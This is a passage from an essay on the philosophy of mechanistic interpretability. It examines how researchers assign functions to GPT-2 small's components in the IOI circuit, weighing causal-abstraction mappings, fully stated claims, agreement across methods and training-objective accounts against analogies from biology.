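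A proposed role must also correspond to something inside the network, and researchers can give themselves too much freedom in deciding what corresponds to what. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task about two pairs of items. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for the task has three steps:

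1. Check whether the first pair matches.
2. Check whether the second pair matches.
3. Answer yes if the results of the two checks are the same.

A different circuit could perform the first check and then compute the final answer directly from all four items. No part of it computes whether the second pair matches, but a researcher can infer this by combining the two values the circuit does compute. If the first pair matches and the final answer is no, the second pair must differ. A researcher who counts such combinations as parts can describe the circuit as carrying out all three steps.

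Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) about the extreme case of this freedom, where researchers may redraw a network's parts in any way that preserves all the information. In that case, any network that solves a task, is large enough and meets a further technical condition carries out every algorithm for that task. Claiming that the network uses one algorithm and not another would then be uninformative, and the skeptic would be right about such claims.

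The remedy depends on what the explanation is for. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived mapping can help people control a network, and they find it hard to see what more anyone could demand if the goal is to explain one precisely defined behavior. But researchers usually also want to predict how a system will handle new inputs. A child who has learned the three-step algorithm with shapes and faces should be able to apply it to arrows, but a mapping that fits only the original items gives no reason to expect that.

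Geiger and colleagues suggest that it may help to allow only linear mappings, under which a weighted sum of activations, for instance, can count as a part. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used such mappings to help predict how models behave on new versions of a task. For example, a task about whether a price falls within a range might switch from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

Geiger and colleagues make these connections themselves, citing both Cummins and the microprocessor study in their work on neural networks. The proof is a less direct problem for the IOI circuit, because researchers who patch whole attention heads do not redefine the network's components. Prediction is still a good test of the roles they assign to those heads. Wang and colleagues used their account to predict that a second "Mary" would cause errors, which tested it against more than the patching scores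 they already had.

### Stating the capacity in full

Researchers can limit their freedom by including every choice in the claim. For example, Zhang and Nanda could replace the claim that head 9.9 has a function in IOI with the claim that, after they replace the names in the first clause, restoring the head's clean output raises the average logit difference by an amount more than two standard deviations above the mean effect for all heads.

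A function claim that states its metric is easy to check, and it doesn't contradict someone else's result with a different metric. The MIB benchmark has much the same advantage because it fixes the metric and the corrupted prompts for everyone.

However, stating a claim in full does not show that the capacity is worth explaining. Mahale's comparison of 15,840 combinations of settings could become 15,840 separate claims, all true but few interesting. Such claims also become too specific to cover what the researchers wanted to understand, which in the case of IOI is more than 15 sentence templates. Geiger and colleagues point out that a task is usually open-ended, and that people often have only a vague idea of what belongs to it.

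Stating a claim in full also doesn't resolve redundancy, because circuits that share few edges can pass the same fully specified test. Researchers could add the search's random starting point to the claim, but the claim would then describe the search as much as the network.

### Requiring agreement across methods

Another option is to accept a function only if several methods agree on it. Huneman defends a version of this idea for biology in his chapter of the 2013 book. He discusses three methods that biologists use to decide which of a trait's effects is its function. He considers it plausible that the function is real when all three methods agree, but not when they diverge.

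The criterion is easy to apply to neural networks, though he does not discuss them. Path patching identified the name movers by their effect on the logit difference. A separate calculation showed that they would raise the score of whichever name they attended to. A flaw in one of these methods would not necessarily affect the other, so their agreement is good evidence. Agreement between EAP and EAP-IG is weaker evidence, because both rely on gradients and may share the same errors.

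Requiring noising and denoising to agree would also reject real functions. Noising one head at a time misses interchangeable heads, and denoising misses heads that only work together. Each method can identify the heads the other misses, but the rule would exclude both kinds. The two methods test different things, so a disagreement between them is informative and isn't a reason to discard either result.

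Agreement is an even less useful test of function across different capacities. On the Atari chip, the transistors with the most consistent results across games were the 1,560 that were necessary for every game and the 1,565 that were necessary for none, so neither group helps explain how Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall. Requiring an attention head to matter for many tasks would similarly favor general-purpose components and discard specialized ones. Agreement is therefore most useful among methods that study the same capacity, which researchers must choose beforehand.

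### Letting the training objective decide

A selected-effect account could take the choice of capacity away from researchers. Training adjusted GPT-2 small to predict the next token in web pages, so predicting such text might be the capacity that determines its components' functions. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* proposes a similar constraint on functional analysis in general. It keeps Cummins's aim of explaining a system's present capacities but adds a condition about the system's history.

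Rabiza applies the language of purposes directly to artificial networks, calling them "teleofunctional mechanisms". But the purpose Rabiza describes is mainly to compute, which every attention head helps to do. Rabiza's argument does not extend to the more specific proposal that the training objective fixes each component's function.

The proposal would settle some disputes. Head 10.7 lowers the model's average loss by suppressing copying, so copy suppression would be its function, and its harmful effect on IOI prompts would be a side effect. The proposal would also let researchers say that a component malfunctions when it fails to do what training retained it for.

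A component that lowers the loss now may be in the network for some other reason. Craver makes a similar point about neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Textbooks give six criteria for identifying one, including that the sending cell releases it in sufficient amounts and that drugs known to block its receptors also block its effect. None of the criteria concerns how the chemical came to be there. Craver grants that evidence of what the chemical can do is the best reason to believe it is there for that purpose, but it would still function as a neurotransmitter if it had come to be used by chance. Similarly, removing a head and measuring the loss shows what the head contributes now, which is some evidence, though not conclusive, about why training retained it.

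The inference is somewhat safer for gradient descent than for evolution. Cummins denied that natural selection explains why organisms have the parts they have. Mutations change an organism's genetic plan regardless of what the new part will do, and selection then weeds out the bad plans without altering the others. In gradient descent, by contrast, a parameter's effect on the loss determines how training changes it. Suppose the loss depends on the strength *s* of a head's output in this way:

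loss = 3 + 0.5 × (*s* − 1)²

When the head's strength *s* is 1, the loss is 3. Removing the head sets *s* to 0 and raises the loss to 3.5. If *s* fell to 0.9, the gradient would be −0.1, and further training would push *s* back toward 1. Training would therefore maintain the head because of its overall effect on the loss.

The gradient still does not identify which of the head's effects was responsible, because it combines them all. Suppose a head lowers the average loss by 0.010 by limiting copying and by 0.003 by making the model less confident, but raises it by 0.004 by interfering with other heads. Removing the head raises the loss by 0.009, but the three effects cannot be recovered from that figure alone. More detailed measurements may also fail to separate the first two effects if limiting copying always makes the model less confident.

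Huneman finds the same difficulty in biology. Evolutionary history may show that selection favored a frog's visual system, but not whether it did so for catching flies or small moving things. Biologists need a further method to decide between such descriptions, and their choice of method depends on what they want to explain. Huneman concludes that selected-effect accounts are closer to Cummins's than philosophers had expected, because both depend on what researchers want to explain.

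Researchers can at least rerun training, which biologists cannot do with evolution. Measuring the finished model's loss cannot replace such an experiment. Researchers could save a model at many points during training and check whether the head developed as copy suppression began to lower the loss. They could also train a second model on text in which copying is always correct. If no similar head appeared, that would be evidence that training produced the original head for its effect on copying, although changing the text might also alter other pressures.

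Even with a complete history of a model's training, researchers would still have to make choices. Predicting web text covers almost everything GPT-2 small can do, so anyone who wants to explain IOI still has to single it out. Many newer models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and a researcher would need a reason to prioritize one objective over the others.

The training objective also does little to explain failures. Craver notes that biologists describe how an oncogene contributes to cancer, although the gene probably survived in spite of that effect. Similarly, researchers who want to know why a second "Mary" causes GPT-2 small to fail need to identify the components that produce the error, even though training never favored them for doing so.
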